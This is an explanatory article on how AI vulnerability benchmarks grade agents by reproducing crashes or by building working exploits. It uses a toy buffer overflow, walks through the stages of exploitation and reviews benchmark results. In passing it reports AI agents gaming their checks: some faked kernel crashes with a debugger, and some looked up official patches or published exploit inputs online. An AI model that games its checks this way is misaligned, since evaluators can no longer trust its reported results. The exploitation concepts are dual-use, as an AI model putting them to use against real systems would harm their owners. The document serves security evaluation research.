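# Crash reproduction and working exploits as success criteria in AI vulnerability benchmarks

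## What separates a crash from a working exploit

AI vulnerability benchmarks are sets of tasks that measure how well a language model can find or attack flaws in software. The model works inside an agent scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. In each task, the agent receives a program with a security bug and has to find or attack it. A checking program or a judge then decides whether the agent succeeded.

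Many benchmarks count a task as solved when the agent produces an input that crashes the program. CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 real bugs from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), works this way. Others require a working exploit, meaning an input or program that uses the bug to achieve a security outcome the attacker wants, such as running their own code or reading protected data. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *ExploitGym* requires working exploits, write that a vulnerability by itself is "not yet an attack".

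### A program with one bug

Crash-based benchmarks consist mostly of memory-safety bugs. A program is memory-safe if every memory access touches only the data it should, and only while that data is still in use. C and C++, the usual languages for operating systems and browsers, leave this to programmers, who make mistakes. *MallocSan* (2026), a paper on a tool for catching such errors, reports that major operating-system and browser vendors attribute 65–70% of the vulnerabilities reported in recent years to them. These errors matter so much because code and data share one memory, and no hardware tag marks which bytes are instructions and which came from a user, as Portland State University's course notes *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations* explain.

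Here is an invented program with one such bug. It reads labels from a file.

```
void read_label(unsigned char *input) {
    char is_admin = 0;
    char name[16];
    int length = input[0];
    for (int i = 0; i < length; i++)
        name[i] = input[i + 1];
    if (is_admin == 1)
        open_settings();
}
```

The first byte of a label gives its length, and the rest is text. The function copies the text into `name`, a 16-byte buffer (a fixed-size stretch of memory). Nothing checks that the length is 16 or less. A byte can hold any number up to 255, so the text can run up to 239 bytes past the end of the buffer. Suppose `is_admin` sits directly after `name` in memory, and the return address, the location where the processor continues once the function ends, comes a little further on.

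If the program receives a label of 17 letter As, the last A overwrites `is_admin` and changes it from 0 to 65, the character code for A. The function only checks whether the value is 1, so the program continues normally. *IdSan* (2020) points out that memory errors generally do not crash a program directly, but overwrite another variable, which causes problems only when the program uses it.

A label of 200 As also overwrites the return address, so when the function ends, the processor jumps to an address made up of As. There is no code at that address, so the operating system kills the program.

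### What a sanitizer reports

A sanitizer is checking code that the compiler adds to a program to detect illegal memory accesses and similar errors, including those that would not otherwise cause a crash. It reports the error and usually stops the program immediately. The survey *SoK: Sanitizing for Security* (Song, Lettner and colleagues, 2018) describes one common method, which places strips of forbidden memory called red zones between variables and raises an alarm when the program touches one. In a build of the toy program with red zones, the 17th A lands in a red zone instead of on `is_admin`, and the program stops.

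AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer, includes a test for almost this case, a write one byte past a 42-byte buffer. KDAB hosts the test file in its online code browser. The expected report includes the error type (stack-buffer-overflow), the size of the write (1 byte), the line of source code and the overflowed buffer. For the toy program, the report would contain the copying line and `name`.

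Developers rely on sanitizers most heavily in fuzzing, a form of automated testing that runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watches for errors. The inputs often go through a fuzz harness, a small program that passes them straight to one part of a larger codebase. A harness for the toy program would call `read_label` directly, bypassing any menus or login screens that surround it in real use.

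A proof-of-vulnerability input, or PoV, triggers a bug and so shows that it exists. Many papers call this a "proof of concept", or PoC. Producing a PoV for a known bug is crash reproduction. A PoV is useful because it shows that the fault is real and that an outsider's input can reach the faulty line. According to LLVM's documentation, *AddressSanitizer* gives no false alarms, in the sense that the errors it reports are real. But a real memory error may not be useful to an attacker. Song and colleagues note that sanitizers deliberately flag even benign errors, such as a write into unused padding, because their exploitability is unknown.

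The report also omits what would have happened next, because AddressSanitizer exits at the first error it detects. It does this because corrupted memory leaves a program in an inconsistent state, which could make later reports misleading. The runs with the 17-letter label and the 200-letter label therefore both stop at the 17th byte and produce the same kind of report. A third label, made of 16 As followed by a byte with the value 1, gives the same result.

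| Label | Build with a sanitizer | Ordinary build | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 As | Stops at byte 17 with an overflow report | Carries on | Nothing |
| 200 As | Stops at byte 17 with an overflow report | Crashes when the function ends | A stopped program |
| 16 As, then the value 1 | Stops at byte 17 with an overflow report | Opens the administrator's settings | Administrator's rights |

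Only the last label is a working exploit, and on a user's machine it would not crash the program at all.

Sanitizers can also miss overflows. If the programmer had packed `name` and `is_admin` into a single record, a red-zone sanitizer would have reported nothing, because such tools put no red zones between the fields of one object. Song and colleagues illustrate this with nearly the same code, a seven-byte name followed by an `isAdmin` field.

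### From the crash to running code

The third label works because the toy program has something valuable right behind the buffer, which an attacker cannot count on. Attackers more often try to redirect the program's execution. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) describes this process in a step-by-step model that later work still builds on. In the terms that benchmarks now use, the stages are roughly as follows.

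1. Reach the code. The input has to make the program run the faulty function. In the toy, any label does.
2. Trigger the bug. Seventeen bytes are enough, and a PoV has done its job at this point.
3. Gain a primitive. Azad (2020), in a survey of iPhone exploits for Google's Project Zero, defines a primitive as a capability won during an exploit that is "reasonably generic". The strong ones let an attacker read or write memory at any address they choose. The toy bug gives a weak one: up to 239 bytes of the attacker's choice, written just behind one particular buffer, and no way to read anything.
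4. Get around the mitigations. A mitigation is a defence that makes exploitation harder without removing the bug. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) loads code and data at unpredictable addresses. A stack canary is a secret value that guards the return address, and the program stops if it finds the value changed.
5. Control the instruction pointer. This is the processor's record of which instruction comes next, and controlling it means making the processor continue at an address the attacker chose.
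6. Run code. Arbitrary code execution means running instructions of the attacker's choice inside the target.

The crash with 200 As is further from a working exploit than it looks. The label overwrites the return address with bytes from the attacker's file, and without mitigations the attacker could replace the As with a real address. With ASLR on, they do not know which address to write. Szekeres and colleagues treat specifying the target address as a separate step, and an attack fails if the attacker cannot do it. With a canary in place, the program detects the overwrite and stops before it uses the forged address. Unless the attacker guesses the address and the canary's value, they need a second bug that leaks both from memory, because the toy bug only writes.

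An attacker who can redirect the processor still may not be able to run their own instructions. Modern processors can block the execution of anything stored in memory meant for data, so instructions inserted through a label would not run. Attackers get around this by chaining together fragments of code that the program already contains. Szekeres and colleagues count a hijack as successful as soon as attacker-specified code starts to run, although a meaningful attack usually also needs calls to the operating system and perhaps higher permissions.

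Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert point out in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* that attackers in practice go through these stages several times, although the layered picture makes exploitation look mostly linear. Attackers use one bug to leak an address, then use that address to do more with the next bug. The order of the stages is still a rough measure of how close an attacker is to a working exploit, and ExploitBench, a benchmark by Lee and Brumley (2026), awards credit in much the same order.

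Some attacks skip the last two stages. The toy's third label does not involve the return address, and the processor follows the path the programmer wrote, but with a corrupted value in `is_admin`. Szekeres and colleagues call this a data-only attack and also use an `isAdmin` variable to illustrate it. Other attacks only read data. Jacobs and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a bug that exposed cryptographic keys. A definition of exploitation that required code execution would exclude both kinds of attack, though the harm can be severe.

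### What a benchmark counts as solved

A benchmark's success criterion is the condition an agent must meet for a task to count as solved. The checker, which papers often call an oracle or a verifier, is the program or judge that decides whether the agent met that condition. For a crash criterion, the checker can be as simple as a sanitizer build and a script that looks for a report, and all three labels in the table would pass.

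A stricter checker might use a flag, a secret value placed where only a successful attack can reach it. Suppose the toy program's administrator settings contain a random string that the agent must submit. The 17 As and the 200 As would then fail, and the third label would pass. A benchmark's score covers only what its checker tests, whatever the benchmark calls the skill. With the same program and the same bug, an agent that submitted the 200 As would score 100% under the looser checker and zero under the stricter one.

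The crash check and the exploit check need separate builds. A sanitizer that stops the program at the first memory error also stops the exploit, so the ExploitGym team rebuilt its ordinary application programs with sanitizers switched off.

A strict checker also has a weakness, since a score of zero shows little about how far the agent got. An agent that fails to capture the flag may have reproduced the crash and then got stuck, or it may never have found the bug. Yan makes this point in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* and suggests partial credit for each step.

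### What the agent has at the start

A score also depends on how much others have already worked out about the bug. An unknown bug, or zero-day, has no description or patch, so the agent has only the program to work from. A known and patched bug, called a one-day or N-day, has a public fix that many users have not installed yet. Most of the benchmarks discussed here use known bugs, because the checker needs something to compare against.

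For a known bug, the benchmark's designers choose what information to give the model. A description of the toy bug might read "`read_label` does not check the length of a label". The patch would be a line that rejects lengths above 16, which reveals both the bug's location and its cause. A crash trace, the record of where the program was when it failed, also narrows the search. A PoV would be the 17 As. Providing it would make a crash task pointless, since the input already causes the crash, but it is a natural starting point for an exploit task.

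Designers disagree about what information it is realistic to give the agent. Lee and Brumley supply the patch but no PoV. ExploitGym supplies a PoV by default, and its designers withhold the patch to keep conditions realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) prefers source code plus a description, and treats the crash trace and the fix as leaked parts of the solution. Each set of inputs suits a different attacker, and real attackers study patches to find the vulnerabilities they fix. Because the inputs differ, two benchmarks with the same success criterion can require different amounts of work.

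Suppose a model scores 80% on a crash benchmark of a hundred bugs, meaning it has produced eighty inputs that end in a sanitizer report. An exploit has to trigger its bug first, so the model could build working exploits for about eighty of those bugs at most, and possibly for none. The actual number depends on the conversion rate, which the crash score doesn't measure. This is the share of bugs the model can crash for which it also reaches a stated higher level of control. At a conversion rate of 5% the model would have four exploits, and at 50% it would have forty.

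## How benchmarks grade by crash

CyberGym is the largest of the crash benchmarks covered here, with 1,507 bugs from 188 open-source projects. In its standard task, Wang and colleagues give the agent a program's source code from just before its developers fixed a bug, a short description of the bug, and a compiled copy of the program. The agent must write a PoV for that bug. The median description is 24 words long and the median codebase has 387,491 lines, so much of the work is finding the faulty code and working out what kind of input reaches it. The agent submits an input through a script, sees the program's output and exit code, and tries again. In one successful run, GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function mentioned in the description, found a sample file of the right format in the codebase, and altered it until the program crashed.

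The benchmark has four difficulty levels, which differ in what the agent gets at the start. Each level adds to the one before it.

| Level | What the agent gets | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The source code before the patch | A search for unknown bugs |
| 1 (standard) | A description of the bug | A public report without a working input |
| 2 | The crash trace of a known PoV | A report that gives the exact location |
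| 3 | The patch and the patched source code | A published fix that many users have not installed |

GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks at level 1 and 3.5% at level 0. The level 0 figure understates what the agent found, because the agent knows nothing about the particular bug the checker looks for and gets no credit for finding a different, equally real one.

### The run before the patch and the run after it

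The checker runs each submitted input on the version from just before the patch and on the patched version, both built with sanitizers. An input solves the task if it triggers a sanitizer crash in the first version but not in the second.

In the toy program, the patch was a line that rejects lengths above 16. The 17 As crash the old version, but the new version rejects them, so they pass the check. If the program also crashed on any empty file for an unrelated reason, an agent could easily stumble on that crash, and a checker that ran only the old version would accept it. The empty file would crash the new version too, so the second run would rule it out.

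A crash from the wrong bug still passes if the patch also prevents that crash. Suppose the toy program counts its labels before it reads them, and the counting code has its own overflow on labels longer than 100 bytes. If the developers fix `read_label` by rejecting long labels as soon as the file opens, they also prevent the counting overflow. An input that triggers this overflow then crashes the old version and runs cleanly on the new one, so it passes without triggering the bug in the description.

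Wang and colleagues reduce this risk when they select bugs. They use GPT-4.1 to screen the developers' notes on each patch, and drop patches whose notes describe more than one fix or give too little detail about the bug. They also remove near-duplicates. The screening depends on how complete the notes are, and a developer may not know that a change also blocks a second bug.

The comparison can also reject a valid input. If a patch blocks only one of two ways to trigger a bug, an agent that uses the other will crash both versions and fail the task, even though it reproduced the described bug. Wang and colleagues found 18 such incomplete patches by way of the crashes their agents produced, and replaced the patched version in those tasks with the first version that fully fixed the bug.

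### Where the bugs and patches come from

All of this depends on having the right patched version. CyberGym's bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects. When OSS-Fuzz finds a bug, it stores the PoV and then checks, usually once a day, whether the newest version still crashes on it. That narrows the fix to a day's worth of changes, which can be a lot. In *ARVO*, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) describe a bug in the image-processing program ImageMagick that OSS-Fuzz marked as fixed at a version that only updated the change log. The real fix was among 14 commits (recorded sets of changes) that touched 83 files. To find it, they rebuild the program at the midpoint of the range, run the PoV, and keep halving the range until they reach the first version that no longer crashes. CyberGym's designers use the same kind of search.

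ARVO is a collection of bugs that researchers can rebuild and trigger again, and it supplied 1,368 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks. Rebuilding old software is difficult because a program from 2018 needs library versions from 2018, and some download links in its build scripts no longer work. In a comparison by Mei and colleagues, OSS-Fuzz's own tools could reproduce only about 37% of the bugs. The researchers raised this to 81% by restoring each library to the right version and repairing dead links. ARVO now holds 6,138 bugs from 311 projects. Each bug has passed a two-sided test with its stored PoV, much like CyberGym's test.

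Their results also show that a "fixed" label can be wrong. More than 300 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed still crashed the newest version of the program. Of the patches ARVO locates automatically, 89.4% are correct. A crash can disappear without a fix, for example when a change elsewhere stops the old input from reaching the faulty line, and the search may then pick the wrong commit. CyberGym's error rate is probably lower than ARVO's because it includes only bugs whose patch notes describe the problem.

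### Other ways to tie a crash to a bug

A checker can also compare the sanitizer's report with the expected error. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 publicly catalogued bugs in C and C++ projects. It accepts a PoV only if the sanitizer reports the correct type of error at the expected location, so an overflow in the wrong function fails. This is stricter than accepting any sanitizer error, but a single memory error can surface at different points depending on the input, so an agent that triggered the right bug by an unusual route could lose credit. The best agent in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the general-purpose coding scaffold OpenHands, produced accepted PoVs for 18.0% of the bugs.

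*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a looser check on harder targets: 100 Linux kernel bugs from a Google programme that pays researchers for working kernel exploits. The agent received only the patch for each bug and had to crash a kernel built from the version just before the fix. A script searched the test machine's logs and counted any kernel crash as a success, because it is hard to tell automatically whether two kernel crashes share a cause. GPT-5.1 Codex Max succeeded on 56 of the 100 bugs in a single run.

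The researchers checked the script's results by reading the logs of all the successful runs and confirmed that each crash occurred at the right point, which makes the 56% more reliable. They also found four cases in which an agent satisfied the crash criterion without triggering the bug, by using a debugger to alter the kernel's memory or call its functions directly. They counted these as failures and added rules to the script to catch them.

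Agents in this study often set breakpoints, which pause the program when it reaches a chosen line. In all 29 failed runs where GPT-5.1 Codex Max set them, the kernel reached at least one. Pu and colleagues conclude that getting to the relevant code is usually not the obstacle to reproducing a crash. The agents had more trouble creating the conditions that make the code fail, particularly with race conditions, where a bug appears only if two operations happen in a certain order. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 29% of those bugs and 64% of the rest.

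### How often the patch comparison gets it wrong

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of different checkers on the same set of agent runs. The benchmark has 344 bugs in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the engines that run web pages' JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. The agent is told which source files to look at, what class of bug to find and what type of error to expect, and has 90 minutes to write a PoV.

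Their own checker has two parts. The first runs each PoV on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the program. The second is a language model that reads the output of all three runs, along with the details of the bug, and decides whether the crash came from the target bug. The crash on the vulnerable version has to match the expected source files and error type. A PoV that also crashes the patched version can still pass if the evidence points to the target bug.

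The researchers then compared this judge with two simpler rules. To establish the correct answers, they inspected by hand every PoV the judge had accepted and every rejected PoV that crashed the vulnerable version. They found that 464 runs across six models had reproduced their bug.

| Checker | Runs credited | Credited for the wrong bug | Valid successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on the vulnerable version | 581 | 117 | 0 |
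| Crash before the patch, clean exit after it | 289 | 29 | 204 |
| Model judge with three versions | 455 | 4 | 13 |

Without a second run on the patched code, a fifth of the credited successes were crashes from a different bug. The patch comparison removed most of these, but it also rejected 204 of the 464 valid successes. One in ten of the remaining credited runs had still triggered the wrong bug.

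The figure of 204 is too high as an estimate for CyberGym. This test required the patched version to exit cleanly, so it rejected runs where the patched program ended with a harmless error code or where the test setup failed. Many of those runs would have passed under CyberGym, which requires only that no sanitizer crash occurs. CyberGym would still reject a PoV that crashes the patched version through a closely related bug, and the researchers document cases of this in the kernel. The bugs also differ, since most of CyberGym's are in ordinary libraries and tools.

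The grading rule can change how models compare. On V8, GPT-5.5 reproduced 49 bugs and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 23. Under the strict patch comparison, they scored 18 and 17, which would suggest the two models are about equally good. Under the rule that accepts any crash, they scored 58 and 42.

A model judge is harder to audit than a fixed rule, and the people who designed this one also evaluated it. They began their hand inspection from the judge's verdicts, although they rechecked every rejection that could have hidden a valid PoV. All 17 of the judge's errors involved the Linux kernel, where crash reports identify the location less precisely than in the browser engines. A fixed rule that used all three versions did worse than the judge, wrongly crediting 61 runs, because it did not check where the crash came from.

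On kernel tasks, the crash criterion can also reward PoVs that work only as root, the account with full control of the system. In an early round of testing, agents ran their PoVs as root. When Lee and colleagues replayed GPT-5.5's successes on kernel bugs that an ordinary user can reach, 49 of 73 no longer worked without root. A crash that requires root is of little use to an attacker who is trying to gain root access. The final version of SEC-bench Pro runs each PoV with the permissions that the bug is supposed to require.

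### Bugs that do not show up as crashes

Crash-based checkers can't detect bugs that break no memory rule. A login page that accepts the wrong password has a serious vulnerability, but a sanitizer would not detect it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues restrict CyberGym to memory-safety bugs in C and C++, and list logic flaws and cryptographic weaknesses as future work.

A sanitizer can miss bugs in a just-in-time compiler. A JavaScript engine uses this kind of compiler to translate frequently used parts of a web page's code into machine instructions while the page runs. To make those instructions fast, the compiler relies on assumptions, such as that a variable always holds a whole number. If a bug in the compiler makes one of these assumptions false, it generates wrong instructions. The first symptom may be a wrong result, with no illegal memory access. Even an out-of-bounds access can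 go undetected, because the sanitizer's checks are added when developers build the engine, before these instructions exist.

SEC-bench Pro includes bugs of this kind and cites earlier research that found many JavaScript engine vulnerabilities do not appear as simple crashes. It partly addresses this by accepting other signals besides sanitizer reports. For V8, its checker also recognises failed debug checks (tests of internal assumptions that developers leave in test builds) and violations of V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain memory corruption. These signals widen the range of bugs a benchmark can cover, but each task still needs some visible failure, so a PoV that only made V8 compute a wrong number would not pass.

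### Why designers chose crashes

Despite these problems, crashes are practical to grade. Wang and colleagues chose reproduction as their main task partly because running the program settles whether it succeeded. A benchmark can check thousands of inputs this way without a human reading the agent's explanations. SEC-bench uses the same signal for two tasks. A PoV passes if the expected sanitizer report appears, and a patch passes if the program still compiles and the report no longer appears. SEC-bench notes that the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, also used sanitizers to decide whether teams had found and repaired bugs.

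OSS-Fuzz bugs appeal to benchmark designers in large part because each comes with a PoV, a build procedure and a record of when the crash stopped, which is nearly everything a benchmark needs. Without those, the work is slow. Mei and colleagues cite an earlier project that needed more than 3,600 hours of human labour to reproduce 368 bugs. SEC-bench automated the process with language models but started from ordinary public bug reports, and its 38,201 initial records yielded only 200 usable tasks. Getting a working PoV was the step that failed most often. CyberGym has more than seven times as many tasks, and ExploitGym later drew on CyberGym's bugs for its exploit tasks.

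Two more successes raise a score by five percentage points on a benchmark with 40 tasks, but by only about 0.1 points on one with 1,507. A larger benchmark can also include enough easy and hard bugs to measure progress on both. In CyberGym, agents did best on bugs whose known PoV is under 10 bytes long. Their success rate fell to around 10% on bugs with PoVs longer than 100 bytes, which make up about two thirds of the tasks.

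Crash reproduction is also useful in itself. Software maintainers need a PoV to confirm a report, identify affected versions and test whether a patch works. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that security experts take about five hours to reproduce a known bug from a public report. Defenders need to fix the bug whether or not the crash could become an exploit, though that possibility affects how urgent the fix is. Attackers also need PoVs, as the first step towards an exploit.

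SEC-bench Pro argues that taking bugs from OSS-Fuzz makes the task easier and narrower than real bug hunting. Most of the entry points are fuzz harnesses that accept a block of bytes, so an agent can make progress by varying those bytes without understanding much of the codebase. CyberGym's descriptions also sometimes name the faulty function. This objection weakens the claim that a high score shows skill at finding bugs. It matters less when CyberGym is used to test reproduction, since people who reproduce known bugs usually start from a description.

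### Unknown bugs and incomplete patches

An input that crashes the patched version fails the CyberGym task, but it may reveal an unknown bug. Wang and colleagues collected 759 such inputs across 60 projects and ran them on the latest version of each program, where 35 still caused a crash. After removing duplicates and tracing the causes by hand, they identified nine previously unreported bugs, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days.

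The team then let agents search the latest versions of 431 projects without giving them target bugs. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, and the researchers confirmed seven previously unknown bugs among them. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes and 22 confirmed bugs. Both models found four of the same bugs, so the search added 25 to the nine from the benchmark runs, for a total of 34. GPT-5 also did better on the benchmark itself, which the researchers take as evidence that CyberGym scores reflect real ability to find bugs. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for it.

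Both searches found far fewer bugs than crashes, because several crashes can have one cause and some turn out not to be new vulnerabilities. Sorting the crashes in these searches required manual analysis. The 34 are confirmed memory errors that project maintainers could act on.

SEC-bench Pro found three bugs in the same way, because its checker flags inputs that crash the latest version. Someone else had already reported one of them. Another was a flaw in V8's sandbox, for which Google paid a $20,000 reward. The researchers themselves extended the agent's PoV for that flaw to arbitrary code execution, which showed that the crash was exploitable.

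### CyberGym scores over time

In the first version of the CyberGym paper, from June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the OpenHands scaffold had the best result, solving 180 of the 1,507 tasks (11.9%). In the later conference version, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 17.9% with the same scaffold. GPT-5 reached 22.0%, although on a random subset of 300 tasks.

These scores are only partly comparable. The 17.9% comes from a run with extended reasoning switched off to save money, and even then one pass through the full benchmark cost about $3,000. GPT-5's 22.0% comes from its high reasoning setting, and with minimal reasoning it scored only 7.7%. A score near 22% on 300 tasks also has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points in either direction. Much of the apparent progress between the two versions of the paper could therefore come from differences in settings and sampling, though the 11.9% and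 17.9% scores both came from the full benchmark with the same scaffold.

The number of attempts also affects the score. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with four scaffolds, which solved similar shares of the tasks but often different ones. Counting a task as solved if any of the four succeeded gave 18.4%, nearly double the best single result. Pu and colleagues saw a smaller effect on kernel bugs, where one run solved 56% and repeated runs together solved 64%. A single run can also include many attempts. SEC-bench Pro counts a bug as solved if any candidate PoV passes, and on V8, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted 927 candidates and GPT-5.5 submitted 100.

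Time limits can have an even larger effect on scores. Opus 4.6 scored 22.3% on the 103 V8 bugs, but it ran out of time on 67 of them. It solved 61.1% of the bugs where it finished, more than GPT-5.5's 48.0%. Those bugs may well have been easier, so Opus might not have beaten GPT-5.5 with more time. But a developer that gave its model more time could report a much higher score without changing the model.

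Agents with internet access can look up answers to benchmarks built from public bugs. In early SEC-bench Pro runs, agents downloaded the official patch or a published PoV for the bug they were meant to reproduce. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 kernel bugs in those runs and 106 in the final offline runs. Other rules changed at the same time, so the loss of internet access may not explain the whole drop. Memorised answers seem to be a smaller problem. Wang and colleagues compared results on bugs disclosed before and after each model's training data ended and found no significant difference for any of the four models they tested.

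CyberGym results now also appear in system cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's capabilities and risks. Wang and colleagues mention the system cards for Claude, Kimi and GLM models. A score from a system card is comparable to the 17.9% only if the scaffold, reasoning setting, number of attempts and set of tasks match.

The 2025 scores are also a poor guide to what the models of 2026 can do. On SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 solved 39% of the bugs and GPT-5.5 solved 58%, with the same scaffold and time limit. CyberGym separated models well in 2025, when scores ranged from 2% or less for some specialised coding models to 17.9%. It becomes less informative as the best models approach a perfect score, because faulty tasks then make up more of the remaining failures. Humans checked a sample of 300 CyberGym tasks and found that the filter for usable descriptions was right 96% of the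 time. If the 4% error rate holds across the whole benchmark, about 60 tasks have descriptions that may not be good enough to work from, and luck on those tasks could account for a gap of two or three points between leading models.

One response is to make the task longer. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with CyberGym, tests agents on discovering a bug, writing a PoV for it and producing a patch, using 920 bugs from 139 projects. This covers more of a defender's job but leaves out exploitation. Wang and colleagues had named exploitation as a possible extension of the original benchmark and said it would need finer-grained checkers than a sanitizer.

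## Why a crash may not lead to an exploit

A crash shows that a program did something its developers did not intend. To build an exploit, an attacker also needs some control over what the program does next. The bug must work in the version people run, and an outsider must be able to reach it. Many crashes fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Bugs that give an attacker nothing to control

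A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address. Programmers set it to zero, or null, to show that it points to nothing. If the program follows a null pointer, the processor tries to access an address near zero, where operating systems normally keep nothing, and the program stops. *MASFuzzer* (2026), a paper on generating fuzz harnesses automatically, describes such a bug in libtiff, a library for reading TIFF images. A function did not check for a null pointer, and the program crashed when it tried to measure the length of text that did not exist. An attacker who triggers such a bug can stop the program, which is a real problem for a server. But the attacker cannot choose the address or the data, so they have no primitive to build an exploit from.

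Reading a few bytes too far often gives an attacker just as little. Suppose the toy program had a safe copying loop, but a later line checked whether the byte just after `name` was zero. A sanitizer would report that read, even though the byte never leaves the program. Heartbleed was also a read past the end of a buffer, but it was serious because the server sent the attacker the data it had read.

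### Errors with no visible effect in the released program

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, checked existing fuzz harnesses for mistakes and repaired the faulty ones. One repair exposed a read past the end of a buffer in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The bug had gone unnoticed for more than 25 years, so it probably had little or no visible effect in ordinary builds. If a crash were the only criterion, a PoV for this bug would count as much as one for a bug that gives an attacker full control of the machine.

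In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley give one credit for an AddressSanitizer report. They give a separate credit, with a stricter test, if the vulnerable version crashes from an invalid memory access while the fixed version exits cleanly.

### What the sanitizer cuts off

A sanitizer stops the program at the first bad access, so its report describes only the first symptom. *SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in bugs found by syzbot, a service that continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel. For one bug in file-system code, the report listed only an out-of-bounds read. When the researchers let the kernel continue past that point, the same operation then wrote to memory, and their analysis showed that an attacker could direct the write to almost any address.

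Other bugs end with the bad read and do nothing more, though their reports can look the same.

### Crashes that only the test setup can cause

Suppose the toy program's import menu rejects every label longer than 16 bytes before it calls `read_label`. Then the missing check inside the function does no harm. A fuzz harness that calls `read_label` directly skips the menu, so a label of 17 As still produces an overflow report. Sheng and colleagues place such crashes outside the threat model (the account of what an attacker can do) if no harness limited to a library's public functions can reproduce them.

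Harnesses also cause crashes by misusing the library, for example by calling functions in the wrong order. In *MASFuzzer*, 27 of 43 distinct crashes came from misuse rather than bugs in the library. *FuzzAgent* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 94% to nearly 100% for three earlier harness generators, and about 20% for its own automated sorting of crashes.

These rates come from automatically generated harnesses, and the handwritten ones in OSS-Fuzz are much better. Sheng and colleagues audited 586 of them and found 53 faults, and maintainers confirmed 45. CyberGym should therefore contain few crashes of this kind, especially since developers patched every bug in it. But developers may patch code because they think it needs fixing, even if an outsider could not have reached it.

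Developers also disagree about what counts as misuse of a library. When a program crashes a library by passing it a null pointer, libtiff's developers see value in adding a check, but the developers of libass, a subtitle library, think the caller is responsible for passing valid input.

Emulators can also cause false crashes. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzing the software built into devices, runs that software on emulated hardware. Emulators often send interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work, at more or less random times. This can put the software in a state that cannot occur on the real device. *FirmReBugger* keeps the resulting crashes but labels them, partly because the same state might be possible on different hardware.

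Sometimes an attacker can reach a bug but gains nothing from it. ExploitGym excludes programs such as mruby, which runs Ruby scripts. Anyone who can supply a script to one of these programs can already use its built-in commands and file access, so an agent could run code without exploiting the memory bug.

### A harmless error that led to code execution

Despite these reasons, it is risky to dismiss a crash because it looks unimpressive, as a V8 bug in ExploitGym shows. ClusterFuzz, Google's fuzzing system, reported the bug in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training data ended. The PoV is five lines of JavaScript. In a debug build of V8, it trips one of the build's extra internal checks and crashes the engine. In the release build, which users run, it only causes a TypeError, an ordinary JavaScript error for using a value in the wrong way.

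Wang and colleagues gave the PoV and a short description to GPT-5.4, which confirmed that the PoV corrupted no memory in the release build. The model then found a different way to trigger the same bug that did corrupt memory, and eventually reached code execution and captured the flag. A separate agent checked that the exploit used the intended bug. Running only the original PoV on the release build would not have shown that the bug was exploitable.

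GPT-5.4 achieved code execution in a test environment with ASLR and V8's sandboxes switched off, but not with these mitigations on. The bug was therefore much more serious than its PoV suggested, but the result is not a working attack on a real browser.

ExploitBench gives further examples, from tests with the V8 heap sandbox and the other standard mitigations on. Bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler rarely cause crashes, yet Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available at the time, reached code execution on three such bugs. On another bug, it demonstrated controlled reads and writes inside the sandbox before it had produced a crash.

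### How often minor symptoms hide serious bugs

SyzScope started with 1,170 Linux kernel bugs whose syzbot reports looked low-risk and searched for high-risk effects of the same bugs. The reports described out-of-bounds reads, reads of freed memory, failed internal checks, warnings, or faults from corrupted pointers. Zou and colleagues counted three effects as high-risk: a write to unintended memory, a call through a corrupted function pointer (which can give an attacker control of the instruction pointer), and an attempt to free memory that the kernel should not free.

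The system combines three methods. For bugs that already had a patch, it first fuzzes variations of the known PoV without stopping at the first error, and uses the patch to confirm that any new effect comes from the same bug. It then analyses the source code for dangerous operations that might follow the error. Finally, it uses symbolic execution, which treats memory an attacker might influence as unknown values and calculates whether any values would lead the kernel to those operations.

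| First symptom in the report | Bugs | With a high-risk effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read of out-of-bounds or freed memory | 287 | 137 (48%) |
| Pointer fault or failed kernel check | 298 | 21 (7%) |
| Warning or information message | 585 | 25 (4%) |
| All | 1,170 | 183 (16%) |

Of the 183 bugs, 173 allowed some kind of unintended write and 42 allowed a call through a corrupted function pointer. The first symptom helps predict whether a bug is more serious than it appears. Bugs first reported as bad reads were about ten times as likely to turn out worse as those first reported as warnings. This may be partly because a report of a bad read identifies the affected memory, which gives the analysis a better starting point. Pointer faults include null-pointer accesses, which Zou and colleagues describe as difficult to get past.

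Showing that a bug can have a high-risk effect falls short of exploiting it. Zou and colleagues did not try to defeat the kernel's mitigations or arrange its memory reliably, and they do not claim that all 183 bugs are exploitable. They examined a few of the function-pointer cases by hand and wrote three PoVs that took control of the kernel's execution.

The 16% could also be too low. The system had only a few hours per bug, and it skipped the fuzzing step for bugs without a patch. The researchers removed every patched bug that already had a high-risk report, even if other reports of the same bug looked minor, so the count leaves out known cases where a minor symptom had a serious cause.

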